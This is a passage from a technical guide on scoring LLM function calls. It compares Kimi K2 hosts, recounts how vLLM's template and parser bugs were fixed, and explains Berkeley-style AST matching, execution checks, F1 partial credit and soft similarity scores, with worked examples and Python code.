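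| Host or serving software | Responses with calls | Valid | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | baseline |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

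Six of the hosts and serving programs, including vLLM and Together, scored between 72% and 76% on schema accuracy, while most of the rest scored above 96%. All of them served the same model, so the difference most likely comes from their software. Moonshot AI advises hosts to add guided encoding, its name for constrained decoding. With about 1,300 calls per host, a gap of two or three points among the six lower scorers could easily be chance.

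The two numbers can rank services differently. Every call that Groq's model made was valid, but it made fewer calls than the official service, often on different requests. Nebius's schema accuracy was 12 points higher than Together's, but Nebius delivered 367 fewer valid calls, because schema accuracy doesn't count calls that a model should have made and didn't.

For Kimi K2 Thinking, schema accuracy ranged from 83.05% at Chutes to 100% at Fireworks. Together and vLLM did better than they had with Kimi K2 0905, but DeepInfra fell from 100% to 86.91%. Chutes and NovitaAI missed the similarity threshold. Chutes scored 68.10% and made 3,657 calls where the official service made 1,958, so something was clearly wrong there. NovitaAI's 72.22% is weaker evidence of a problem, because it is less than a point below a threshold that is itself a rough figure based on a few repeated runs.

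Neither number measures whether the calls were right. Trigger similarity compares only whether a call happened, so a host whose model searches the web where the official one opens a page loses no points, as long as the arguments fit the schema. A host that copies the official service's needless calls scores better than one that avoids them. EvalScope has adapted the public half of the test for its own evaluation software, and given the two schemas it prints, an invented field could pass in at least some of the test. EvalScope notes that the dataset keeps the official calls so that later metrics could compare the arguments. It also found malformed JSON in the arguments of a few earlier calls in the test conversations, which its version has to clean up before the test can run.

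Moonshot AI has since moved to a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes many of the odd benchmark scores users reported to misused decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. It began enforcing the right settings in its own service, but then found widespread differences between that service and other hosts. The new test first checks that a host enforces those settings. It keeps the two tool-call measures and adds tests of reading text in images, interpreting pictures, long mathematical answers and software engineering. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

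### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

The vLLM row in the table above shows the result after a long repair, which vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes. vLLM is open-source software for running language models. In the first attempt at the test on vLLM, the same version of Kimi K2 made 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. On Moonshot AI's service, it had made 1,286, all valid. The engineer who investigated found three causes, none of them in the model's weights.

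The biggest fault was a missing marker in the prompt. A chat template turns a conversation into the text that the model receives, which should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template added the marker only if the caller set a particular option. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a template declares by name. Kimi's template accepted this option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt by hand and sending it directly to the model, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot AI changed the template to declare the option.

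The second cause was an empty message. When the model calls a tool without writing any prose, the conversation history stores an empty string. vLLM converted that string into a list with one empty text item. The template expected a string, so it wrote the list into the prompt literally, including the brackets. A change to the template made it handle both forms.

The third was an overly strict parser. Kimi gives each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM read the function's name from it by splitting the ID at the dot. When the history contained IDs in another style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The split failed, and vLLM threw away a good call. Moonshot AI's own service avoids this by first renaming every ID in the history, and the company recommends that other hosts do the same.

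| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with calls | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid | 218 | 1,007 |
| Failed validation | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy | 87.9% | 76.0% |

After the fixes, schema accuracy fell by 12 points while the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. Before the fixes, the model rarely made a call, so there were few to check against the schema. Trigger similarity reflects the change more accurately. It reached 83.57% after the fixes, about what the official service scores against itself. Precision was 81.96% and recall 85.24%, so vLLM and the official service agreed on about 1,086 calls, vLLM made about 239 that the official service didn't, and vLLM missed about 188 that the official service made.

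The remaining 318 failures included calls to tools that the request didn't offer. In one case the model called an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. The official service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. A scorer that checked the function name first would have separated these calls from calls with bad arguments, making the 318 failures easier to explain.

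### What forcing the output to fit a schema achieves

The Enforcer is a form of constrained decoding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* used the Berkeley benchmark to measure how constrained decoding affects tool calls. Each model ran with and without the constraint, using five random seeds and 40 single-call items per seed. The book's "format validity" is the share of outputs that parse under the required schema, so it combines the parsing check with the schema check.

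| Model | Format validity, free | Format validity, constrained | AST accuracy, free | AST accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.575 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

With the constraint, Qwen3-8B's format validity rose by 0.155 and its AST accuracy by 0.055, or 31 more valid calls and 11 more correct ones out of 200 outputs. About 62% of the calls that were valid without the constraint were also correct. If the constraint didn't change those calls, only about a third of the newly valid ones were correct. The model seems to break the format more often when it also gets the answer wrong. The book doesn't report per-item results, so some correct calls may have become wrong and some wrong ones correct. It also doesn't record which version of the benchmark software it used.

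Llama and Mistral already produced valid output every time, and the constraint changed nothing. Nearly half of their calls were wrong in ways a schema can't detect. When decoding is constrained to the schema, schema validity no longer measures the model. It should be 100%, and any failure points to a bug in the decoding software or a scorer using a different schema.

The study left out a fourth model because the parser couldn't read the format of its calls. The model scored 0.975 for abstention, mostly because the scorer counted unreadable calls as abstentions.

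Constrained decoding slowed text generation on vLLM by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, which many products could accept. Its effect on accuracy varied much more. On 200 school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 80.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when the software enforced it, while Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points. *The Constraint Tax* found a similar drop with calendar calls, where the forced calls were all valid but fewer than half were correct. Yet the same Llama model lost nothing on the Berkeley items. One plausible reason is that a mathematics problem needs written working, which a rigid format can leave too little room for, while a simple tool call needs very little. The book didn't test this. Developers can measure the effect on the model they plan to use by scoring it with and without the constraint, comparing the arguments with the right answer.

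## Comparing the call with reference answers

Output E satisfies the schema of `book_table` but books the wrong day. To catch this error, a scorer compares the call's syntax tree with that of the reference call. The comparison is easy to program, but it is hard to decide how far a call may differ from the reference and still count as correct.

### Gorilla's sub-tree matching

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the method in *Gorilla*, where they trained a small model to write calls to machine-learning libraries. They took 1,645 calls from three public collections of models (Hugging Face, Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub) and had GPT-4 write ten user requests for each. They decided against tests that run the code because a request often has several right answers. For example, more than 40 models can classify an image, and one family of them, Densenet, comes in four configurations.

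Their checker parses the model's code, finds the call and looks for it in the database. The paper works through a call like this one:

```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

```
torch.hub.load
├── repo_or_dir = "pytorch/vision"    compared
├── model       = "densenet121"       compared
└── pretrained  = True                ignored
```

The researchers chose which arguments to compare for each function. Here they are the code repository and the model name, and both match a database entry, so the call is correct. The checker ignores `pretrained` because it is optional. The compared part is a sub-tree, a smaller tree inside the call's full tree.

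If the model had asked for `densenet999`, the call would match nothing in the database, and Patil and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, their word for a call to an imagined tool. If it had loaded `densenet121` to transcribe speech, the call would match a real entry that does the wrong job, which they count as an error. These are some of their results for Torch Hub, where the models had no documentation to consult:

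| Model | Correct | Hallucination | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 59.13% | 6.98% | 33.87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.38% | 18.81% | 32.79% |
| GPT-4 | 38.70% | 36.55% | 24.7% |

GPT-4 invented about five times as many calls as Gorilla but made fewer ordinary errors. Gorilla had an advantage because it was trained on other requests from the same collection.

The hallucination count is reliable only if the database is complete. Torch Hub has fewer than a hundred calls, all of them in the database, so a call that matches nothing is very probably invented. The Hugging Face list covers only 925 of roughly 200,000 models, so a call to a real model could be counted as a hallucination. For Hugging Face, the researchers checked only whether models other than Gorilla named the right domain, so those models just had to pick one from a limited set of options.

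Ignoring optional arguments makes scoring lenient. Without `pretrained=True`, the Densenet call loads a network with random weights, which can't usefully classify anything. A scorer that compared only the three required arguments of `book_table` would pass C, D and G, so an indoor table, an invented phone number or a request for a window seat would not change the score.

### Lists of possible answers

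Two of the researchers behind Gorilla later helped build the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose checker compares every argument. Patil and colleagues present its method as one that scales easily to thousands of functions, since the checker doesn't need a working copy of each. The reference gives a list of acceptable values for each argument. For the Blue Door request it could be:

```json
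{"book_table": {
    "restaurant": ["Blue Door"],
    "date":       ["2027-03-12"],
    "party_size": [4],
    "seating":    ["outdoor"]}}
```

An empty string in a list of accepted values means that the call may omit the argument. If the user hadn't mentioned seating, the list would be `["indoor", ""]`, which accepts both a call that asks for an indoor table and one that omits the argument and uses the default.

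The rules below come from Llama Stack's 2025 port of version 3. The Berkeley team has kept changing its own package (PyPI lists a release numbered 2026.3.23), so anyone who needs the exact rules should read the code of the release they run. This Python function simplifies the port's check for a single call and covers strings, numbers and booleans.

```python
import re

TYPES = {"string": str, "integer": int, "number": float, "boolean": bool}

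def normalize(value):
    if type(value) is str:
        value = re.sub(r"[ ,./\-_*^]", "", value)
        return value.lower().replace("'", '"')
    return value

def compare(name, args, tool, answers):
    if name != tool["name"]:
        return "wrong function"
    fields = tool["parameters"]["properties"]
    for field in tool["parameters"].get("required", []):
        if field not in args:
            return f"missing required argument: {field}"
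    for field, value in args.items():
        if field not in fields or field not in answers:
            return f"unexpected argument: {field}"
        expected = TYPES[fields[field]["type"]]
        if expected is float and type(value) is int:
            value = float(value)
        if type(value) is not expected:
            return f"wrong type: {field}"
        if normalize(value) not in [normalize(a) for a in answers[field]]:
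            return f"wrong value: {field}"
    for field, allowed in answers.items():
        if field not in args and "" not in allowed:
            return f"missing optional argument: {field}"
    return "match"
```

The checks run in this order: function name, required arguments, then each argument's name, type and value, and finally any omitted optional arguments. The function stops at the first problem. Here are the eight outputs:

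| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| A | match |
| B | wrong type: `party_size` |
| C | missing optional argument: `seating` |
| D | unexpected argument: `phone` |
| E | wrong value: `date` |
| F | match |
| G | unexpected argument: `notes` |
| H | does not parse |

AST accuracy is the share of calls that fully match the reference. Here it is therefore 2 out of 8, or 25%, although five outputs were schema-valid. The AST checker finds errors in C, E and G that the schema check couldn't detect.

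D and G get the same label, even though `book_table` declares a notes field and has no phone field, because the checker labels an argument unexpected if it is missing from either the schema or the reference. To tell the two apart, a test writer can put `"notes": [""]` in the reference, and G then fails with a wrong value.

The label can also depend on the order of the arguments in the call. The checker finishes one argument before it starts the next, so a call with both E's date and B's party size is labeled as a wrong value if the date comes first and as a wrong type if the party size comes first. The score is zero either way, but a table of error types built from these labels is a little arbitrary.

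### Types, strings, lists and dictionaries

The type rules are stricter than JSON Schema in some ways and looser in others. For `party_size`, the checker accepts `4` but rejects `true` and `4.0`, although JSON Schema allows `4.0` as an integer. The checker accepts a whole number in a decimal field, so `p=1` matches `p=1.0`. It doesn't convert numbers inside lists, so `[1, 2.5]` fails against `[1.0, 2.5]`.

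Before comparing two strings, the checker normalizes both by removing spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^`, changing capitals to lower case, and turning single quotation marks into double ones. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to avoid penalizing a model for writing "April 1,2024" where the reference has "April 1, 2024". F passes because "Blue Door" and "blue-door" both become "bluedoor".

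The checker normalizes any strings in a list, then checks that the list has the same items in the same order as the reference. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) trains models with a checker of this kind and also describes its list matching as order-dependent. Suppose the restaurant wants a plain list of guest names and the user names four people. A call with the right names in another order fails unless the reference includes that order too, so the reference would need all 24 possible orders to accept the names in any order.

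For a dictionary (a JSON object parsed by Python), the reference lists the acceptable values for each key. An extra key fails the call, and so does a missing one unless its list contains the empty string. A list of dictionaries has to match position by position. The checker doesn't test types inside a dictionary, and Python treats 1 and `True` as equal, so a guest with `"high_chair": 1` matches a reference of `true`, even though a schema check would reject that value.

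The port uses only the type and the list of required fields from the schema, and ignores `enum`, `pattern` and `format`. A call with `seating="OUTDOOR"` therefore matches even though the schema allows only "outdoor", because normalization lowercases strings. Running the schema check first catches this error.

The port can also crash on other tools, because it looks up types under the names in the Berkeley data, such as `float` and `dict`, and has no entry for JSON Schema's `number` or `object`. If the reference included the list of guest objects from the previous section, the type lookup would crash on every call that included guests. One error handler covers both parsing and comparison, so the port would report the crash as invalid syntax and give the model zero. A tool without a `required` list crashes it in the same way.

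### Java and JavaScript

Some Berkeley items require a call in Java or JavaScript. The port parses these with a separate library, tree-sitter, and keeps every argument as text. A converter then turns the text into a Python value of the type that the tool declares, and the comparison continues as before. According to a comment in the code, the converted value always has the right type, so the type check finds no errors.

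Neither Java nor JavaScript has named arguments, but the parser treats an assignment inside the parentheses, such as `date="2027-03-12"`, as a named argument. An ordinary Java call, `bookTable("Blue Door", "2027-03-12", 4)`, loses its arguments in parsing and fails because required fields are missing. These categories therefore partly test whether a model adopts an unusual notation. IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) raised concerns about these evaluations, and the Berkeley team later reworded the questions to make them clearer.

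### Matching several calls

When a request needs several calls, their order usually doesn't matter. The port first checks that the model made the right number of calls. It then pairs each reference call in turn with the model's first unused call that matches it. If any reference call has no match, the whole item fails.

Taking the first match can reject a correct answer. Suppose the user wants two otherwise identical tables, one outside and the other anywhere, and the reference lists the "anywhere" table first:

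1. The model makes two calls, the first with `seating="outdoor"` and the second with no seating.
2. The "anywhere" reference accepts the first call and uses it up.
3. The "outdoor" reference has only the second call left, which doesn't match.

The item fails, even though the opposite pairing works. Listing the stricter reference first can avoid this. Trying other pairings before failing the item is more reliable. This is a standard matching problem and takes little compute for a handful of calls.

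The order of calls sometimes matters. If a restaurant allows only one booking per customer, a user who asks to cancel a booking and make another may need the cancellation to happen first. The port contains a routine that enforces order, but its main function never uses it.

### How matching errs

A scorer can fail a right call (a false rejection) or pass a wrong one (a false acceptance). String normalization prevents many false rejections and causes some false acceptances:

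| Reference | Model's value | After normalization | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2027-1-11" | "2027-11-1" | both "2027111" | wrongly accepts |
| "192.168.1.11" | "192.168.11.1" | both "192168111" | wrongly accepts |
| "-20" | "20" | both "20" | wrongly accepts |
| "Blue Door" | "The Blue Door" | "bluedoor", "thebluedoor" | probably wrong to reject |
| "18:30" | "18.30" | "18:30", "1830" | probably wrong to reject |

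In the first pair, 11 January matches 1 November. Two-digit months and days prevent this, since "2027-01-11" and "2027-11-01" stay different, which is another reason to enforce the format. The minus sign disappears only when the model writes the number as a string in a string field.

No single rule works for every string. Removing punctuation makes sense when comparing restaurant names but causes errors with network addresses. A better scorer would choose a comparison for each parameter, such as parsing dates, matching identifiers exactly and normalizing names. This takes a few lines of code per parameter, but someone has to decide what each parameter means.

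Listing acceptable values separately for each argument causes another kind of false acceptance. Suppose a user asks to heat the house to 20 degrees Celsius, and the thermostat tool takes a number and a unit. To allow either scale, the reference lists 20 and 68 for the number, and Celsius and Fahrenheit for the unit. A call for 68 degrees Celsius then matches. The reference should contain two complete calls instead, but the port uses only the first reference call for a single-call item.

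Benchmarks with the same kind of score set different conditions for a pass. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) requires the whole parsed object to be identical to the reference, except for some exempted tokens. If the restaurant's name isn't exempt, F fails and only A passes. It also sends broken JSON back to a model for repair, which shouldn't help H.

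*UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to judge calls by the Berkeley rules. Its prompt requires the judge to follow the standard strictly but also lets it accept a string in place of an integer in some cases, which the port's code doesn't allow, so B might pass. The same eight outputs could score one, two or three out of eight, depending on the "AST" metric. Unlike the code, a judge may also give different verdicts on the same call.

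### What possible answers cost

Listing the acceptable values for each argument saves some work over listing whole calls. Three acceptable names and four acceptable date formats take seven entries but cover twelve different calls. However, whoever writes the reference answer has to think of every acceptable value before seeing the outputs, and a correct call that uses a missing value will be rejected.

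The lists also contain mistakes. Gorilla's release notes, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025), describe more than 20 corrections to test questions, tool definitions or reference answers since the previous version. One changes "reigion" to "region" in a reference answer, so a model that spelled the word correctly presumably failed before the fix.

Other changes in that release correct the types of reference values, since a wrong type can reverse a verdict. Suppose the Blue Door item had listed `"party_size": ["4"]`. The port lets an argument match the type of the reference value instead of the schema type, a rule meant for calls that pass the name of a variable. B's string would then pass. A's integer would pass the type check but fail the comparison, because 4 and "4" are different values. Validating the reference call against the schema would catch the mistake.

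### Parameters that defeat the lists

A list of accepted values works when an argument has few right values. It fails for an email body, a search query or a piece of code, because too many different texts would be acceptable. The port has no way to mark an argument as "anything reasonable", so the test author must either leave out such tools or reject nearly every good answer. High AST accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how well a model writes messages or queries.

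In *Less Is More* (2026), models answered questions about software by querying a graph of the program's structure. When Qwen 72B wrote the queries directly, 26.7% were identical to the reference, but 43.3% returned the right result. If every identical query also returned the right result, exact matching rejected 38% of the queries that worked, usually because the model reached the same answer by another path through the graph.

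The gap was smaller in a second design, where the model filled in a JSON specification and ordinary code turned it into a query. The code produces exactly one query for each specification, so differences in wording disappear. Tool designers can use the same idea, since a flight search with separate fields for origin, destination and date is much easier to score than one that takes a sentence, and probably easier to call correctly.

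If a tool has to take free text, the scorer can compare the other arguments exactly and score the text separately. It could check that the text contains certain facts, or give partial credit for similarity to the reference.

### Running the call instead

The alternative to matching is to run the call and compare the result with the expected one. The Berkeley benchmark also has items of this kind, among them the die question from the first section. Inspect Evals reproduces its data, which asks for an exact match on the result. The probability of five sixes in 20 rolls, with a 60% chance each time, is about 0.0013. A model could also ask for 15 rolls that aren't a six, each with a 40% chance: `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)`. The answer is the same, but a tree comparison would reject the call. (An exact match might reject it too, if the two calculations round differently in the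 last digit.)

Execution and the Berkeley tree comparison give different results more often for list arguments. Adding up `[3, 2, 1]` gives the same total as `[1, 2, 3]`, so execution accepts both, but the tree comparison accepts only the order in the reference.

Running the call is not always stricter about meaning, though. Llama Stack's port includes the Berkeley code for comparing results, which has three rules:

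| Rule | A call passes if | A wrong call that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| exact match | the result equals the recorded one | one that happens to give the same result |
| real-time match | the number is within 20% of the recorded one | the price of another share that costs about the same |
| structural match | the result has the recorded type and, if it is a list or dictionary, the same length or keys | the weather in the wrong city |

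(A comment beside the second rule still gives the margin as 5%.) The two loose rules exist because prices and weather change between the day the author records a result and the day of the test. Like the structural match, the check for calls to web services ignores values. It requires a success code, the same field names as the recorded response and, if the response is a list, the same length, so it can miss a wrong city that a tree comparison would catch.

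Running the calls also requires working tools. The IBM researchers found the web-service category brittle because services were unavailable or limited the number of calls. According to Gorilla's release notes, the Berkeley team updated the recorded web results and made the software skip execution tests when the user has no access keys. The port contains the execution code, but its scoring function only compares trees.

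A test of `book_table` shouldn't make real bookings, so the developer would build a stand-in service with its own small database, run the model's call there, and compare the stored booking with the one the reference call produces. This settles F, as long as the stand-in looks up restaurants the way the real service does.

A compromise that takes less work is to keep comparing calls but ignore differences that the software would handle. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* does this with an "execution-aware" score, which runs nothing on a phone. The function names must match the reference in the same order. Every required argument must be present and correct, except for two yes/no settings that the phone's software fills in with "no". The model may add or drop any other optional argument that the schema allows, but an argument that the schema doesn't declare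 fails the call because it would crash the software.

On 965 test items for an extended set of phone actions, the fine-tuned model scored 76.5% with strict matching and 100.0% with the relaxed rule. A second model, trained on a combined dataset, also scored 76.5% with strict matching but 96.0% with the relaxed rule, so the four-point difference between the models appeared only under the relaxed rule. On 961 items from Google's original test, the relaxed rule raised the score of Google's own model by just 0.4 points, so its effect depends heavily on the test and the model.

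The perfect score needs some caution, because this rule can't see an optional argument that the user asked for and didn't get. It would pass C, with the user indoors, and G, with its unrequested window seat. Here are all four approaches applied to the eight outputs, assuming that the first and third compare strings exactly:

| Output | Required arguments only | Berkeley checker | Execution-aware rule | Run on a stand-in service |
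|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B | fail | fail | fail | pass if the service converts "4" |
| C | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| D | pass | fail | fail | pass if the service ignores unknown fields |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| F | fail | pass | fail | pass if the service recognizes the name |
| G | pass | fail | pass | fail, if the test compares notes |
| H | fail | fail | fail | fail |
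| Passes | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 4 |

The Berkeley checker and the stand-in service can disagree only on B, D and F, and whether they do depends in each case on how the booking software behaves. Average scores can't show such disagreements. In June 2024, IBM's Granite model scored 84.11 on the Berkeley categories that compare trees and 86.50 on those that run the calls. The two sets contain different questions, so similar averages don't mean that the methods would agree on any particular call. Measuring agreement requires scoring the same outputs both ways.

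## Giving partial credit for partly correct calls

AST accuracy is zero for both E and H, although E is wrong only in the date and H is an unfinished string. Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for a partly correct call. Scorers usually calculate it by counting arguments.

### Precision, recall and F1

The arguments of a call form a set of name-value pairs. The reference call for the Blue Door request has four: restaurant, date, party size and seating. The scorer counts the pairs in the model's call that match the reference (*m*), all the pairs in the model's call (*p*) and all the pairs in the reference (*r*). Precision, recall and F1 then work as they did for trigger similarity, the measure for comparing hosts:

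- precision = *m* / *p*, the share of the model's arguments that are right
- recall = *m* / *r*, the share of the reference's arguments that the model supplied
- F1 = 2*m* / (*p* + *r*)

An extra argument lowers precision and a missing one lowers recall. A wrong value lowers both, because the model has added a name-value pair that the reference lacks and missed one that the reference contains.

| Output | *m* | *p* | *r* | Precision | Recall | F1 |
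|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.889 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.889 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 4 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| All | 25 | 29 | 32 | 0.862 | 0.781 | 0.820 |

The table uses the Berkeley rules for comparing values, so "blue-door" matches and F gets full marks. With exact string comparison, F would score 0.75.

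These eight outputs have an AST accuracy of 0.25 and a mean F1 of 0.77. The difference comes from B, C, D, E and G, which each have one fault and score 0 on AST accuracy but between 0.75 and 0.889 on F1.

Adding up the counts before calculating F1, as in the last row, gives a pooled F1 of 0.82, which is higher than the mean only because of H. The mean gives H an eighth of the weight, but in the pooled score H accounts for only four missing arguments among the 61 that the formula counts. Without H, both scores would be 0.88, which is also what a scorer would report if it silently skipped outputs it couldn't parse. Among published benchmarks, *ToolLIFT* (2026) averages its F1 for tool names over the test items, while *M^3-Bench* (2025) pools its counts of matching calls.

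An argument that the reference marks as optional should count towards *r* only when the call includes it. If the right response is to make no call, a model that correctly makes none has no pairs to count, and the formula divides zero by zero. In that case, the scoring function in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives 1 for no call and 0 for any call. When the reference call has no arguments, the function gives full marks for arguments if the model's call also has none, and half marks otherwise.

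### Scoring names and values separately

A scorer can apply the same formula to function names alone, or to parameter names without their values. A to G all name the right function, so the mean F1 for function names is 0.88. For parameter names it is 0.83, because C omits a parameter and D and G each add one. For full pairs it is 0.77, because the wrong values in B and E now count too. Comparing the three scores shows roughly where the model goes wrong.

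Averaged over six test sets, IBM's Granite model had an F1 of 0.87 for function names and 0.59 for arguments, according to *Granite-Function Calling Model*. The best competitor, Cohere's Command-R, scored 0.88 and 0.62. Both models were better at choosing the function than at filling in its arguments, though some of the gap may come from the scoring, which required exact matches. On one test set, ToolAlpaca, several models scored about 0.9 for function names, but none scored above 0.47 for arguments. When every model scores that low, the reference answers may contain errors and are worth checking.

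Definitions vary here too. *m&m's* (2024) joins a tool's name and its argument names into one string and compares the strings. If each string holds all the argument names of a call, a call with one missing name gets no credit, so C, D and G score zero. The benchmark also compares sets of tool names. Sets ignore repeats, so calling `book_table` twice when once was enough doesn't lower this score.

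Scoring the arguments alone can also reward a call to the wrong function. Suppose the restaurant service has a `cancel_table` tool with the same parameters, and the model calls it with all four values from the Blue Door request. The argument F1 is 1, though the call would cancel a booking. Scorers usually solve this by counting parameter names only when the function is right, and values only when the parameter name is right, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) does.

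### Pairing several calls

With partial credit too, the score for a request that needs several calls can depend on how the scorer pairs them with the reference calls. Suppose the user asks for two tables for four at Blue Door on 12 March, one outside and one inside. The reference lists the outdoor table first. The model makes two calls:

1. an indoor table for four on 12 March, which is entirely right
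2. an outdoor table for two on 3 December, which has the wrong date and party size

These are the numbers of matching arguments for each possible pair:

| | Model's indoor call | Model's outdoor call |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: outdoor | 3 | 2 |
| Reference: indoor | 4 | 1 |

A greedy scorer takes the reference calls in order and pairs each with the best unused model call. It pairs the outdoor reference with the model's indoor call, which has three matches, rather than its outdoor call, which has two. That leaves the indoor reference with the outdoor call and one match. The greedy score is 4 out of 8, for an F1 of 0.5, and neither pair matches fully. The best assignment pairs indoor with indoor and outdoor with outdoor. It scores 6 out of 8, for an F1 of 0.75, and the indoor pair matches fully.

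The code below tries every pairing. It uses the `normalize` function from the simplified Berkeley checker, and each reference again lists the acceptable values for each argument.

```python
from itertools import permutations

def matches(args, answers):
    return sum(
        normalize(value) in [normalize(a) for a in answers.get(field, [])]
        for field, value in args.items())

def best_total(calls, references):
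    calls = calls + [("", {})] * (len(references) - len(calls))
    return max(
        sum(matches(args, answers)
            for (name, args), (ref_name, answers) in zip(order, references)
            if name == ref_name)
        for order in permutations(calls, len(references)))
```

The second line of `best_total` adds empty calls if the model made too few. Trying every order is fine for five or six calls, but ten calls have more than three million orders. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment without trying them all. *AuditKIT* (2026) uses a related method for calls that either match or don't, so that the scorer never rejects a correct answer because it paired calls in the wrong order.

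Many scorers still pair calls greedily. *Tool-R0* (2026) pairs each reference call with the highest-scoring unused prediction, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* pairs calls greedily by function name. If the latter ignores arguments when pairing, a model that makes both bookings correctly but in the opposite order has its seating marked wrong twice and scores 6 out of 8 on arguments.

Extra calls also need a penalty. In F1, they lower precision because their arguments add to *p*. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* instead subtracts 0.1 for each extra call.

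### Soft scores for text

F1 still counts every value as either right or wrong, which is too harsh for free text. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) at Amazon tried a softer score in *CONFETTI*, a benchmark of 109 conversations between a user and an agent, both played by human annotators. The conversations cover 86 tools for travel booking, human resources, issue tracking and meetings. The benchmark tests the model at 506 points where the agent should make a call, giving it the correct conversation up to each point.

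Their "soft AST" score compares the function name, the parameter names and any non-string values exactly. For strings it uses AlignScore, a trained model that measures how consistent two texts are, so a reworded value can earn most of the credit. The paper doesn't give the formula that combines these parts into a score for the call. (It also measures invented parameters, with a language model as the judge.)

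| Model | Soft AST score |
|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 40.91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.46% |
| Nova Micro | 33.97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.19% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.30% |

(The paper's abstract gives 40.01% for Nova Pro.) Scores fell further when the agent had to make several calls before replying. For two calls in a row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.46%. Part of that fall comes from multiplying the scores of the calls in a chain, so two calls that score 0.7 each give 0.49. There were only 46 chains of two calls and 47 longer ones, so small differences between models on chains mean little.

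Newer models do much better. Laskar and colleagues used the same soft score on the 313 turns that need a call, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 75.9% from text. Qwen3 models ranged from 26.6% (0.6 billion parameters) to 70.7% (32 billion).

The same study suggests that a soft score can hide many failures. It converted each request to speech in six ways, producing 1,878 spoken items. In 229 of these (12%), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Live's call matched the reference exactly from text but was wrong from speech. Yet the soft score fell by only 2.6 points, from 73.0% to 70.4%. Some calls presumably improved with speech, which would offset the losses. Partial credit may also have limited the drop, since 57.2% of the 229 failures had the right tool and fields but a wrong, incomplete or misheard value, and a misheard string can still earn some credit. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

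### Where similarity misleads

Similarity scores do worst on values where one character matters. *UniToolCall* (2026) first looks for an exact match after standardizing both values, then measures similarity with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order and calculates an F1 from its length. These are the scores if the software splits text at spaces and punctuation:

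| Reference | Model's value | Same meaning? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027-03-12 | 2027-03-13 | no | 0.67 |
| 2027-03-12 | 2027-12-03 | no | 0.67 |
| 2027-03-12 | 12 March 2027 | yes | 0.33 |
| 4417 2290 8861 | 4417 2290 8867 | no | 0.67 |
| window seat, please | a seat by the window | yes | 0.25 |

The two wrong dates each score twice as high as the right date written in words. If the argument in the fourth row were an account number, a call that sent a payment to the wrong person would get two thirds of the credit.

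A learned measure would probably recognize the paraphrase in the last row, but numbers can be hard for learned measures too. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Each test item had a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The result doesn't directly apply to AlignScore, which is a different kind of model, and *CONFETTI* reports no test of how AlignScore treats dates or identifiers.

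The problem is common in tool calls because dates, phone numbers and booking references all arrive as strings, so a rule that compares every string loosely also compares these loosely. Giving each parameter its own comparison rule avoids this. *ToolTalk* (2023) has a comparison function for every tool that takes an action. For a calendar event, the optional description hardly affects the verdict if the conversation never mentioned one.

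### Partial credit as a training signal

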